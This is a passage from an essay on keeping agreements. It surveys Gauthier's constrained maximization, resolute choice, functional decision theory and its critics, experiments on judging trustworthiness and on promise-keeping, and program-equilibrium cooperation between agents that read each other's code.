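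Gauthier also reasoned by "taking others' dispositions as fixed", and Sobel asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on one's own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that because of this assumption, Gauthier's argument applies only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not to a group in which everyone is choosing rationally. The assumption makes little difference with only the two dispositions in the table above, because the constrained maximizer never does worse, but it matters more when people can choose among other dispositions.

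### Dispositions that do better

Peter Danielson, in *Which Games Should Constrained Maximizers Play?*, worried that philosophers debating whether constrained maximization is rational or moral might overlook Gauthier's invention of a new kind of agent, one who benefits from her moral constraint. Danielson thought this invention could be improved and proposed the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates with others only when its own cooperation is necessary to secure theirs. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, who cooperate however others behave. Given Ann's and Ben's payoffs and visible dispositions, each type acts as follows.

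| Type | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constrained maximizer | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Against a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and does better whenever it meets someone who cooperates unconditionally. This advantage may not last, since people may give up unconditional cooperation if it keeps earning them 0. But they earn 0 only when reciprocal cooperators or straightforward maximizers exploit them. Among constrained maximizers alone, an unconditional cooperator gets 3 from everyone, so nothing discourages others from cooperating unconditionally too. Once unconditional cooperators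 make up more than half of such a population, a straightforward maximizer who joins it averages more than 3 and does better than the constrained maximizers. Reciprocal cooperators keep unconditional cooperation from becoming that common by exploiting those who practice it.

Objecting that it is unfair to exploit people who have done no wrong would assume a moral constraint, and Gauthier wanted to derive such constraints without assuming any. A better reply for him is that people can also refuse to deal with anyone who exploits the trusting. If enough people did so, the reciprocal cooperator would get 1 from each of them instead of 3. The best disposition therefore depends on which others are common, and payoffs alone do not single out Gauthier's. In practice, promising to cooperate whatever the other side does can remove a reciprocal cooperator's only reason to keep their side of an agreement.

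A convincing impostor would do better still. If Ben mistakes Ann for a constrained maximizer, she gets 5, and she can do the same to every honest person she meets. By the third step of the argument, being a constrained maximizer is advantageous only insofar as people cannot successfully pretend to be one. Gauthier admitted that an insincere assurance sometimes works. He confined his argument to cases where the agent reasonably expects sincerity to serve her better than deception, and said only that these are common enough to deserve attention. He therefore has an answer only for knaves who lie badly, so much depends on how well people can judge one another, which needs a separate calculation.

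### Gauthier's revisions

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier at first defended every part of his 1986 theory. From 1993 he no longer did, though he kept the idea of morality as a rational agreement. He came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from the assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if the other does, and the difficulty is trust. He also stopped describing rationality as the maximization of utility and wrote about ways of deliberating instead.

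In the 1994 article, Gauthier judged whole courses of action. Ann cannot choose to assure Ben sincerely today and let him down tomorrow, since being sincere involves intending to help. She can either make no promise, which brings her 1, or make it and keep it, which brings her 3. When tomorrow comes, helping is still part of the best course she could have chosen, and she is better off than if she had never promised. On this account, a promise made in good faith can lose its force if the situation turns out significantly different from what she reasonably expected.

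Gauthier's comparison with never having promised causes trouble when an agreement involves risk. Suppose Ann accepts 2 points from Ben and promises to pay him 10 if hail destroys his crop, which has a one in ten chance. On average she gains a point, so the promise is worth making. But if the hail comes, paying will leave her 8 points worse off than if she had never promised. By Gauthier's comparison she then has no sufficient reason to pay, so she could not sincerely offer the insurance. Gauthier had noticed this difficulty with threats, and Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that it arises equally for assurances. She explores a repair that counts a chance of benefit as a benefit, so that Ann has received something of value even if the hail comes.

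Gauthier went further in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. He argued that rational interaction should be judged by optimality rather than maximization, so people should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to the others. Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, describes this as a conversion. On this view, it is simply rational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier calls it a "dogma" that an individual's act is rational only if it maximizes.

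This avoids the disputed fourth step, since Gauthier no longer has to argue from the best disposition to an act that isn't best for the agent. But Pareto-optimality alone is not enough. If Ann lets Ben down after he has helped, she gets 5 and he gets 0, and that outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped him would leave her worse off. It is unacceptable because Ben gets less than the 1 he would have had if neither had helped. Of the four outcomes in the farmers' game, only mutual help leaves both better off than if neither had helped. Gauthier therefore also needs an agreement on terms and a principle of fairness to choose among the outcomes that benefit everyone.

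The revision gives up much of what made the 1986 argument striking. Gauthier had tried to lead the Foole to keep his covenants by starting from the Foole's own idea of rationality. Now the Foole can deny that it is irrational to leave a mutual benefit unrealized when he can do better for himself. Gauthier's late essays defend the new view by comparing morality to friendship. A person who acts only for his own benefit cannot be a true friend, so he misses the benefits of friendship, and Gauthier thinks the same holds of a moral life. The comparison is persuasive about the value of caring for reasons other than one's own advantage, but it brings Gauthier closer to the view that Ann needs different preferences or a different conception of her reasons. *The Gauthier Contract (2017)* also objects that even the revised theory is further from real circumstances, and less useful to someone consulting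 it, than Gauthier supposed.

### What survives

Few participants in the debate deny that being a reliable partner can benefit a person when others can recognize that reliability, and Parfit and MacIntosh both accept it. So, judged purely by her own aims, Ann may have a good reason to become someone who will help Ben in her last week. This argument applies only when her disposition affects what others do, and it does not show that Gauthier's exact rule is the best disposition to have.

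Philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational for Ann to help Ben once he has finished, if she cares only about her own results. Sugden offers a defense of Gauthier that doesn't depend on the fourth step. He reads Gauthier as giving each person advice that is good as things are. The advice remains good if others follow it too, and everyone is better off if all do. On this view, a theory of rational choice has to recommend something at least as good as what people can achieve without it. Parfit could accept the advice and still say that Ann acts irrationally when she follows it.

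The disagreement may make no difference to what Ann does if her disposition is firm. But it will matter if she can revise that disposition, because someone who thinks that keeping her word tomorrow would be a mistake has a reason to look for a way out tonight. Ben therefore has a reason to ask which view she holds before he starts work.

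## Choosing a policy in advance: resolute choice and functional decision theory

Gauthier's critics asked why a good disposition should make every act that expresses it rational. Other writers compare whole plans or decision procedures, and ask whether an agent can have reason to follow the best one even when another act would benefit her more. If so, Ann's disposition need not have changed by the time Ben's corn is ripe. She only has to see that helping him is part of the best plan, or is what the best procedure would lead her to do.

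### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone, say Ann, a million dollars if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine reads her intention at midnight, and if she intends to drink, the money is in her bank account by morning. She may keep it whether or not she drinks. The billionaire forbids tricks such as hypnosis or paying someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

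By tomorrow afternoon Ann will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill for a day. She can see this tonight, which makes it hard for her to intend to drink. The million dollars gives her a reason to have the intention, but no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them.

Ann's promise to help with the harvest raises the same difficulty if Ben is a good judge of sincerity. In 1994 Gauthier adopted the view that an agent should compare whole courses of action. On that view, Ann should help Ben, and she should also drink the toxin, because getting a million dollars and being ill for a day is better than getting no money and staying well. The conclusion is easier to accept about the harvest, perhaps because Ben needs the help, whereas Ann's illness would benefit nobody.

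### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), compared three ways of handling a plan that one expects to want to abandon. Ann plans to accept Ben's help today and help him tomorrow.

A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best today without asking whether she will carry it out. Tomorrow she compares 3 with 5 and stays at home. Ben won't come if he can foresee this.

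A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want tomorrow and rules out any plan she would then drop. She makes no promise and gets 1, unless she can bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Leaving her plow with Ben would bind her, but binding usually lowers the payoff. If carting the plow there and back takes off half a point, she ends with 2.5.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan and then carries it out because she adopted it. She gets 3 and can leave the plow where it is.

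McClennen defended resoluteness by pointing out that the sophisticated chooser, who treats her later self as an opponent, does worse by tomorrow's standards as well as today's. On either day she would rather have 3 than 1 or 2.5. He therefore rejected what he called separability, the principle that one should choose at each point as if the decision problem began there. Someone who accepts separability considers tomorrow morning in isolation, as a choice between 3 and 5. McClennen thought a rational person could instead let the plan settle the choice, because only someone who does so can get the 3 points. On his view, the plan gives Ann a reason she would lack if she woke up to find her corn harvested without having made a plan.

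A critic will answer that when tomorrow comes, Ann can no longer end up with 1 or 2.5, so it doesn't matter then that she has avoided them. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that a rational agent can nevertheless be resolute. According to some, it can be reasonable not to reopen a settled question, and a person who doesn't reopen it will act on her plan. This helps Ann if she goes to Ben's field without thinking about it, but not if something makes her reconsider. According to others, ways of deliberating should be judged by their benefits, and it is rational to act on a beneficial one even against one's present preferences. This infers that a particular act is rational from the benefits of the general way of deliberating that leads to it, and Parfit rejected the same inference for dispositions.

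### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid that step by changing what the agent takes herself to be choosing. One of their main examples comes from Parfit.

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000. Should the hitchhiker pay once she is safely in the city?

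Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, given how things already stand. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying would only make her $1,000 poorer, so if she follows this theory, she doesn't pay. Knowing this, she cannot honestly say in the desert that she will, so the driver most likely leaves her there.

According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Its followers often do well when others can predict them, because being the kind of person who cooperates is good news. But this hitchhiker already knows that she has reached the city. If she learned that she had paid, she would learn only that she was $1,000 poorer, so she doesn't pay either, and the driver leaves her too.

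A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks what her decision procedure should output in this situation, whenever anyone runs or predicts it. The driver probably foresaw that output, picking her up if it was to pay and leaving her behind if it was to refuse. She prefers to live, so she pays.

The advantage of paying doesn't depend on a driver as good as this one. Suppose that the driver judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the hitchhiker is someone who would pay or someone who wouldn't, and count death in the desert as 0. A policy of paying is worth *p* × 999,000 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000. Paying is the better policy when

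*p* > 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03 percent.

| Chance that the driver judges correctly | Average result of a policy of paying | Average result of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 60 percent | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 50 percent | $499,500 | $500,000 |

The threshold is so low because the fare is a thousandth of what the ride is worth. With Ann's payoffs, Ben would have to judge correctly more than two thirds of the time, because she gains 2 points by letting him down and his help is worth at most 4 to her.

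Everyone in this debate accepts the table, but they disagree about whether it gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay after the driver has dropped her off.

### Subjunctive dependence and the FDT rule

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their central idea with calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336. Neither causes the other's answer, but one cannot coherently imagine only one of them giving a different answer. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other. When two systems compute the same function, they call the systems' behavior subjunctively dependent on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. They think a good predictor relates to the person she predicts roughly as one calculator relates to the other.

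They state each competing theory as a rule for choosing an act *a* given the agent's observations *x*. In each rule, E(*V* | …) is the expected value of the outcome under a certain supposition. The marker "do" means setting something to a chosen value, working out what changes as a result, and leaving everything else alone.

- Evidential decision theory: choose the *a* with the highest E(*V* | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*).
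- Causal decision theory: choose the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*).
- FDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, and *G* for her map of what depends on what. In the last rule, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of her own decision procedure, given those beliefs and her observation *x*. When she compares her options, she therefore varies a mathematical fact that her body, the driver's forecast and any copy of her may all reflect, whereas a causal theorist varies only what her body does.

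The rules also treat the observation *x* differently. Under the evidential and causal rules, the hitchhiker takes it as given that she is in the city. Under FDT, she uses that observation only to identify which output to vary, the one for someone who has arrived and not yet paid, so she can count that output's effect on whether she would have arrived at all.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference in a case that involves no promise. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. A causal theorist takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. A follower of FDT takes only the closed box because she expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both.

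Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for functional decision theory (FDT). First, followers of the rival theories would pay to be bound in advance to act as FDT requires, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Second, a follower of evidential decision theory will sometimes pay not to learn something, which a rational person shouldn't need to do. Third, people who follow FDT get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from this one.

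They also identify the main gap in the theory. To apply the rule, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not actually have, and they have no general method for working out what else would then be different. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Benjamin Levinstein for an academic audience, relies on the same notion of dependence.

### Updateless decision theory and binding

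Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is a close relative of FDT. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and judges it by the beliefs she had before observing anything. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on both theories, describes the aim as the highest expected value according to those earlier beliefs. She can still use what she learns. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that someone who once expected to like avocado sandwiches would have to choose avocado even after finding that she preferred hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, even by her earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

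In other cases, the best policy differs from the act that is best once the agent learns what has happened. For example, Ann promises to insure Ben against hail. On Gauthier's 1994 theory, she had no sufficient reason to keep that promise once the hail had come. But if Ben insures only with people who will pay, a policy of paying gains Ann a point on average. An updateless agent in her place therefore pays, because she judges the policy by what she expected before the storm.

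Academic philosophers had discussed a similar question as "binding". Some defended standard decision theory by saying that if a person does badly only because she cannot bind herself, her reasoning is not at fault. Christopher Meacham rejected that defense in 2010 and described a "cohesive" theory, on which one should do what one would originally have wanted to bind oneself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares list him and Dai among those who had explored similar ideas. Like updateless decision theory, Meacham's proposal holds that an agent should judge her choice from an earlier standpoint, but it does not need any view about procedures that two people share.

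These two ideas are separable, and the hitchhiker needs only the earlier standpoint. If she could choose in the desert, before the driver looked at her, a causal theorist would tell her to commit herself to paying, because doing so would affect what the driver saw. Barnett's student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a causal theory of this kind in which the agent chooses policies. This agent ignores some of her observations, and Barnett argues that this becomes a virtue when she has to give others assurances they can rely on.

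### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which the best policy leads to a terrible act. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one else will learn what happens.

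According to FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box and burn to death. If his decision procedure selects that box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and kept it empty, so he saves $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring him should take the act that brings him most.

Demski commented on the essay that one should not describe a decision problem without specifying how agents predictably get into it. The case implies that other outcomes were possible, and we should judge the agent's choice by how well it does across all of them. By that standard, taking the left-hand box is the better policy for anyone who would rather run a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death than pay $100, and people accept far larger risks whenever they drive across town to save money. Another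 commenter noted that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty box, an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor was wrong about him, and his best policy is to take the left-hand box when it looks empty and the right-hand one when he sees a bomb in the left.

Demski's reply explains why one might want to have the policy, but the man in front of the bomb still gains nothing by following it. Supporters of FDT accept this, as they accept that Ann loses by paying after the hail. Most people will agree with them that Ann should pay, but that may be because Ben has a claim on her. Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether people want the hitchhiker to pay because betraying someone who saved her life seems wrong. They point out that many of the same people would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure.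 They conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, but one could equally conclude that people want the hitchhiker to pay because she promised to, in which case the example is weak evidence for a theory about self-interest.

### Running the same procedure

MacAskill also doubts that FDT has definite implications in ordinary cases. A predictor can do better than chance without anything like a model of the agent. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how this agent chose last time. Since she isn't running his procedure, under FDT the link should count as a mere correlation, like the shared color of the calculators, and he should take both boxes. Demski suggested that supporters of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that they would then lose much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the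 predictor worked.

Predictors range continuously from a crude statistical sign to a full simulation, so FDT implies that somewhere in this range a tiny change in the predictor reverses what one ought to do. MacAskill finds this implausible. He also denies that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure, because the machine itself does not always determine what it computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours would not and omits it wherever ours would show one. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator computes something different from ours, but if they use it the opposite way, it computes the same thing in another notation.

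The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, raised the related problem of impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, everything follows from a false mathematical assumption, including contradictions. If the hitchhiker reasons this way, then supposing that her procedure produces an output it doesn't produce lets her derive both that the driver rescues her and that the driver doesn't. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation". Some possible agents do pay, so nobody has to imagine that mathematics is different. This seems an improvement for the hitchhiker, though she would still need a rule for what else to vary when she supposes that she is a different kind of agent.

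Demski thinks other decision theories face versions of these problems too, particularly when an agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own behavior. Even if so, FDT still lacks the clear verdicts its supporters claim. The theory is clearest about exact copies and faithful simulations, and vaguest about one person judging what another will do.

### Whether doing better proves anything

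The argument that followers of FDT end up richer has drawn the most criticism. Schwarz describes a blackmailer who threatens to ruin a man unless he makes a single payment of $1. The man knows he will never be in such a position again, and Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, he should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably not have targeted someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz answers that the man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

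He adds that who does better depends on which people one compares. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better, but among people in general, those known to refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. Even then, FDT can do badly. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so it advises him to have them. A causal theorist in his place would not have children and would live more happily.

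Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always invent a situation that punishes a given theory. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she came to do it. A predictor who rewards anyone who would take one box is fair by this test, but one who scans brains for causal decision theorists is not. They concede that they can't state the test precisely. If someone punishes whoever acts as a copy of a particular FDT follower would, the punishment depends only on behavior, yet that follower cannot escape it as others can. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 forum post, defends the idea of fair problems and argues that critics would never subject other decision theories to such scrutiny.

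MacAskill thinks that comparing causal decision theory with FDT confuses what the theories are for. Causal decision theory is about which acts are rational. If FDT is about which procedure it would be best to have, the two don't compete, and no one could in practice run either at every moment. He prefers to apply causal decision theory to everything. This lets him say that the best sort of person cooperates and keeps promises, but that breaking a particular promise may still be rational. Parfit said much the same of dispositions. Schwarz would get the benefit differently, by building an agent who reasons causally but cares about other people, an approach MacIntosh had also favored.

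In July 2026 the blogger Elias Schmied tried to reconcile the two sides in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*. He suggests that a causal theorist can commit herself now to always doing whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. She can still call her later acts irrational, but she will pay the driver and even take the box with the bomb. Schmied compares this to deciding at night to get up early, which sometimes works. He told a reader that he ultimately thinks the acts themselves are correct, but offers the commitment account to people who don't.

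The proposal is attractive because it removes much of the dispute over the word "rational", but it does not solve Kavka's problem. If Ann believes that tomorrow she will have no reason to help Ben, she may find that her resolution tonight is only a hope that she will help him. People do make and keep such resolutions, especially once they see breaking them as a betrayal of themselves, so the difficulty may be smaller in practice than in theory. But someone who describes her commitment as a way of forcing herself to be irrational gives herself an argument for dropping it.

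### Which parts apply to people and companies

No one simulates Ann or a company's board exactly, but even a rough prediction can reward a good policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that such problems arise only with perfect predictors, and give the example of programmers who can foresee with 90 percent accuracy whether their program will cooperate with them. A policy of paying benefits the hitchhiker even if drivers are only slightly more likely to rescue people who would pay than people who wouldn't. Reliability benefits Ann only if Ben is more than twice as likely to help her when she is reliable as when she isn't. Ben can base his prediction on gossip, her record or the look on her face.

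Ann can accept this much and remain a causal decision theorist, provided she adopts the policy before Ben decides. Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal decision theorists would change how they decide for future predictions but not for those already made. Schmied points out that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody was predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to make a difference.

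A supporter of FDT needs logical dependence to make the stronger claim that Ann should help Ben now even if she never adopted any policy, Ben misjudged her, and his work is done. The supporter has to hold that Ben's judgment depended on the decision Ann is about to make. This is not absurd for an individual. The driver in Parfit's case detects lies, so she is reading the hitchhiker's forecast of the hitchhiker's own decision, and people make such forecasts partly by rehearsing the decision. The dependence is as strong as that self-knowledge, which may be weak in someone who has never been in such a position.

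The link between outsiders' predictions and the eventual decision is weaker for a company. The executives who announce a policy may sincerely expect to keep it, but other people may be in charge when keeping it becomes expensive. Outsiders judge the company by its past conduct, its incentives and its written rules, none of which reproduces the reasoning of a future board. Its leaders therefore have good reason to adopt rules early that outsiders can examine and successors will find hard to change. They have much weaker grounds for telling those successors that customers' or regulators' earlier trust depended on the successors' own decision, in the way that one calculator's answer depends on that of another running the same calculation.

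The same limit applies when parties cannot observe each other. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, Ann should cooperate, according to FDT, because her copy will decide whatever she decides. An inexact match can be enough. If Ben would make the same choice as Ann with probability *p*, whatever Ann chose, then cooperating brings her 3*p* and defecting brings her *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above about 71 percent. But the match has to hold when she changes her mind. Two rival firms may have made the same choice eight times out of ten because they faced the same market. If one of them now cooperates, that record gives it little reason to expect the other to do so too. Barnett thinks that arguments like FDT's matter in practice mainly for AI systems, which may have copies running the same program and source code that others can read.

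## Whether others can tell that you will keep your word

Ann gains nothing from a policy of keeping agreements if Ben cannot tell that she has it. Gauthier's argument is simplest when everyone can see everyone else's disposition. But he thought real people are only translucent, meaning that others can tell their disposition better than by chance but not with certainty. In *Morals by Agreement* he worked out how much better than chance is enough for his argument to work.

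### How well people must judge one another

Gauthier put the payoffs on a scale from 0, for a cooperator whose partner defects, to 1, for the partner who defects. Each party gets *u*′ when neither cooperates and *u*″ when both do. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other, and so cooperate, with probability *p*. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one deceives and exploits her with probability *q*. In all other meetings nobody cooperates.

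A constrained maximizer can therefore count on *u*′, plus what she gains from successful cooperation, minus what she loses to deceivers:

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by deceiving a constrained one, so he expects

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Her result is better than his when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives the condition in Gauthier's book:

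*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term is the gain from cheating relative to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from meeting cheats, and it grows as honest people become rarer. Gauthier illustrated the condition with *u*′ at one third and *u*″ at two thirds, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1/*r*. Ann's and Ben's payoffs, divided by 5 to fit the scale, give a *u*′ of 0.2 and a *u*″ of 0.6.

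| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* needed, Gauthier's payoffs | *p*/*q* needed, Ann's and Ben's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 2.5 |
| 25 percent | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 percent | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1 percent | 101 | 51.5 |

In Gauthier's own example, half the population are constrained maximizers, who cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with cheats. The ratio of these two rates is 3.3, just above the required 3. When nearly everyone is honest, both columns approach 2, which is why Ben had to be more than twice as likely to help a reliable Ann as an unreliable one.

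Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the condition sets an upper limit on *q*. With Gauthier's payoffs, the condition holds only if cheats fool honest people less than a third of the time when half the population is honest, and less than one time in eleven when only a tenth is. Suppose everyone judges everyone else correctly with the same probability, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest people then recognize each other only if both judge correctly, while a cheat succeeds whenever the honest person misjudges them. People would then need to be right about 79 percent of the time in the evenly divided population and 92 percent of the time in the mostly dishonest one.

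The condition also implies a tipping point. With Gauthier's payoffs and a *p*/*q* of 4, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers when they make up more than a third of the population, and worse when they make up less. Honesty could therefore spread in one town and die out in another where people judge character equally well, because the first town started with more honest people.

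The formula treats *p* and *q* as fixed, though cheats have a reason to try to seem honest. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that guilt and sympathy show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. But he noted that scrutinizing people takes effort. When cheats are rare, people stop looking closely, and cheats prosper until scrutiny is worth the effort again. For this reason, he expected honest and dishonest people to coexist.

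### What strangers can see in half an hour

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested whether people can detect cooperators. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two, and predicted what each would do. Almost 74 percent of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for random guesses, and predictions of defection were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random guesses.

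This is well above chance, but it falls short of Gauthier's condition. The published percentages imply that players expected cooperation from about 89 percent of those who cooperated and about 60 percent of those who defected. Even if *p* were as high as 0.89, the ratio would be only about 1.5. With 74 percent of the population honest, Gauthier's payoffs require a ratio of about 2.4. The calculation is rough, since some who defected may have been constrained maximizers who distrusted their partner. Still, the players' main error was trusting people who defected, which is the most harmful mistake to make.

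Later experiments confirm that people have this ability but do not show that it is much stronger. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, ran three new, similar studies and pooled them with the other replications they knew of. People again predicted one another's choices better than chance after a brief meeting, even though their partners had a motive to mislead them.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people a television game in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for money. The observers estimated the probability that each contestant would cooperate. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. They correctly expected contestants who volunteered a promise to be more reliable.

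Lies are also hard to detect. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids, whether statements were true. The judges believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to believe a truth as a lie.

These experiments all tested judgments about strangers. Ben has lived next to Ann for years, knows how she treats people who can do nothing for her, and can ask the miller about her. Nobody has measured *p* and *q* for neighbors or business partners in a comparable way, so the experiments do not refute Gauthier's guess that real people often meet his condition. They do count against relying on a sincere appearance to convince a stranger that you will keep your word.

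### What a promise adds

Promises also affect behavior between strangers who will never meet again. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg studied a game between two anonymous players. The first could end the game, leaving both with $5, or hand the decision to the second. The second could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first a five in six chance of $12. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second had taken the $14 or had rolled the die and lost.

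Without messages, 44 percent of second players chose to roll, compared with 67 percent when they could first write a message to their partner. The share of first players who trusted their partner with the decision also rose, from 56 to 74 percent. A message did not guarantee cooperation, since a third of second players still declined to roll. The form of the promise also mattered. When Charness and Dufwenberg later let players send only a ready-made promise, it had little effect.

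Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing expectations they have raised. Vanberg (2008) tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* After the players had exchanged messages in pairs, he gave half of them a new partner. The player making the decision knew about the switch and could read what the new partner had heard from someone else, but the new partner did not know about the switch. A player whose new partner had received a promise from someone else therefore faced the same expectations as a player who had made the promise personally. About three quarters of players kept their own promises, but only a little over half did what someone else had promised their new partner.

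Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word, apart from any wish not to disappoint. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found that people also kept promises more often when they believed the other party was counting on them. Either way, a promise gives others some of the assurance that Gauthier expected them to get from seeing a person's disposition. Even if Ben is a poor judge of character, he can have reason to ask Ann for a promise, preferably in person and in her own words.

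Vanberg's finding is less encouraging about inherited promises. A farmer who buys Ann's land, or a manager who takes over a predecessor's pledge, may feel much less bound by the promise than the person who made it.

### Agents whose code others can read

A computer program could in principle be easier to read than any person. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each farmer gets 3. If Ann submits anything else in the hope of getting 5, Ben's program defects, so she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even in a game played only once. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain the same wide range of bargains that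 the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a program that differs from it by one extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code is quite different. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so we can prove that the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement for which we can prove this is itself provable. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and each program finds it.

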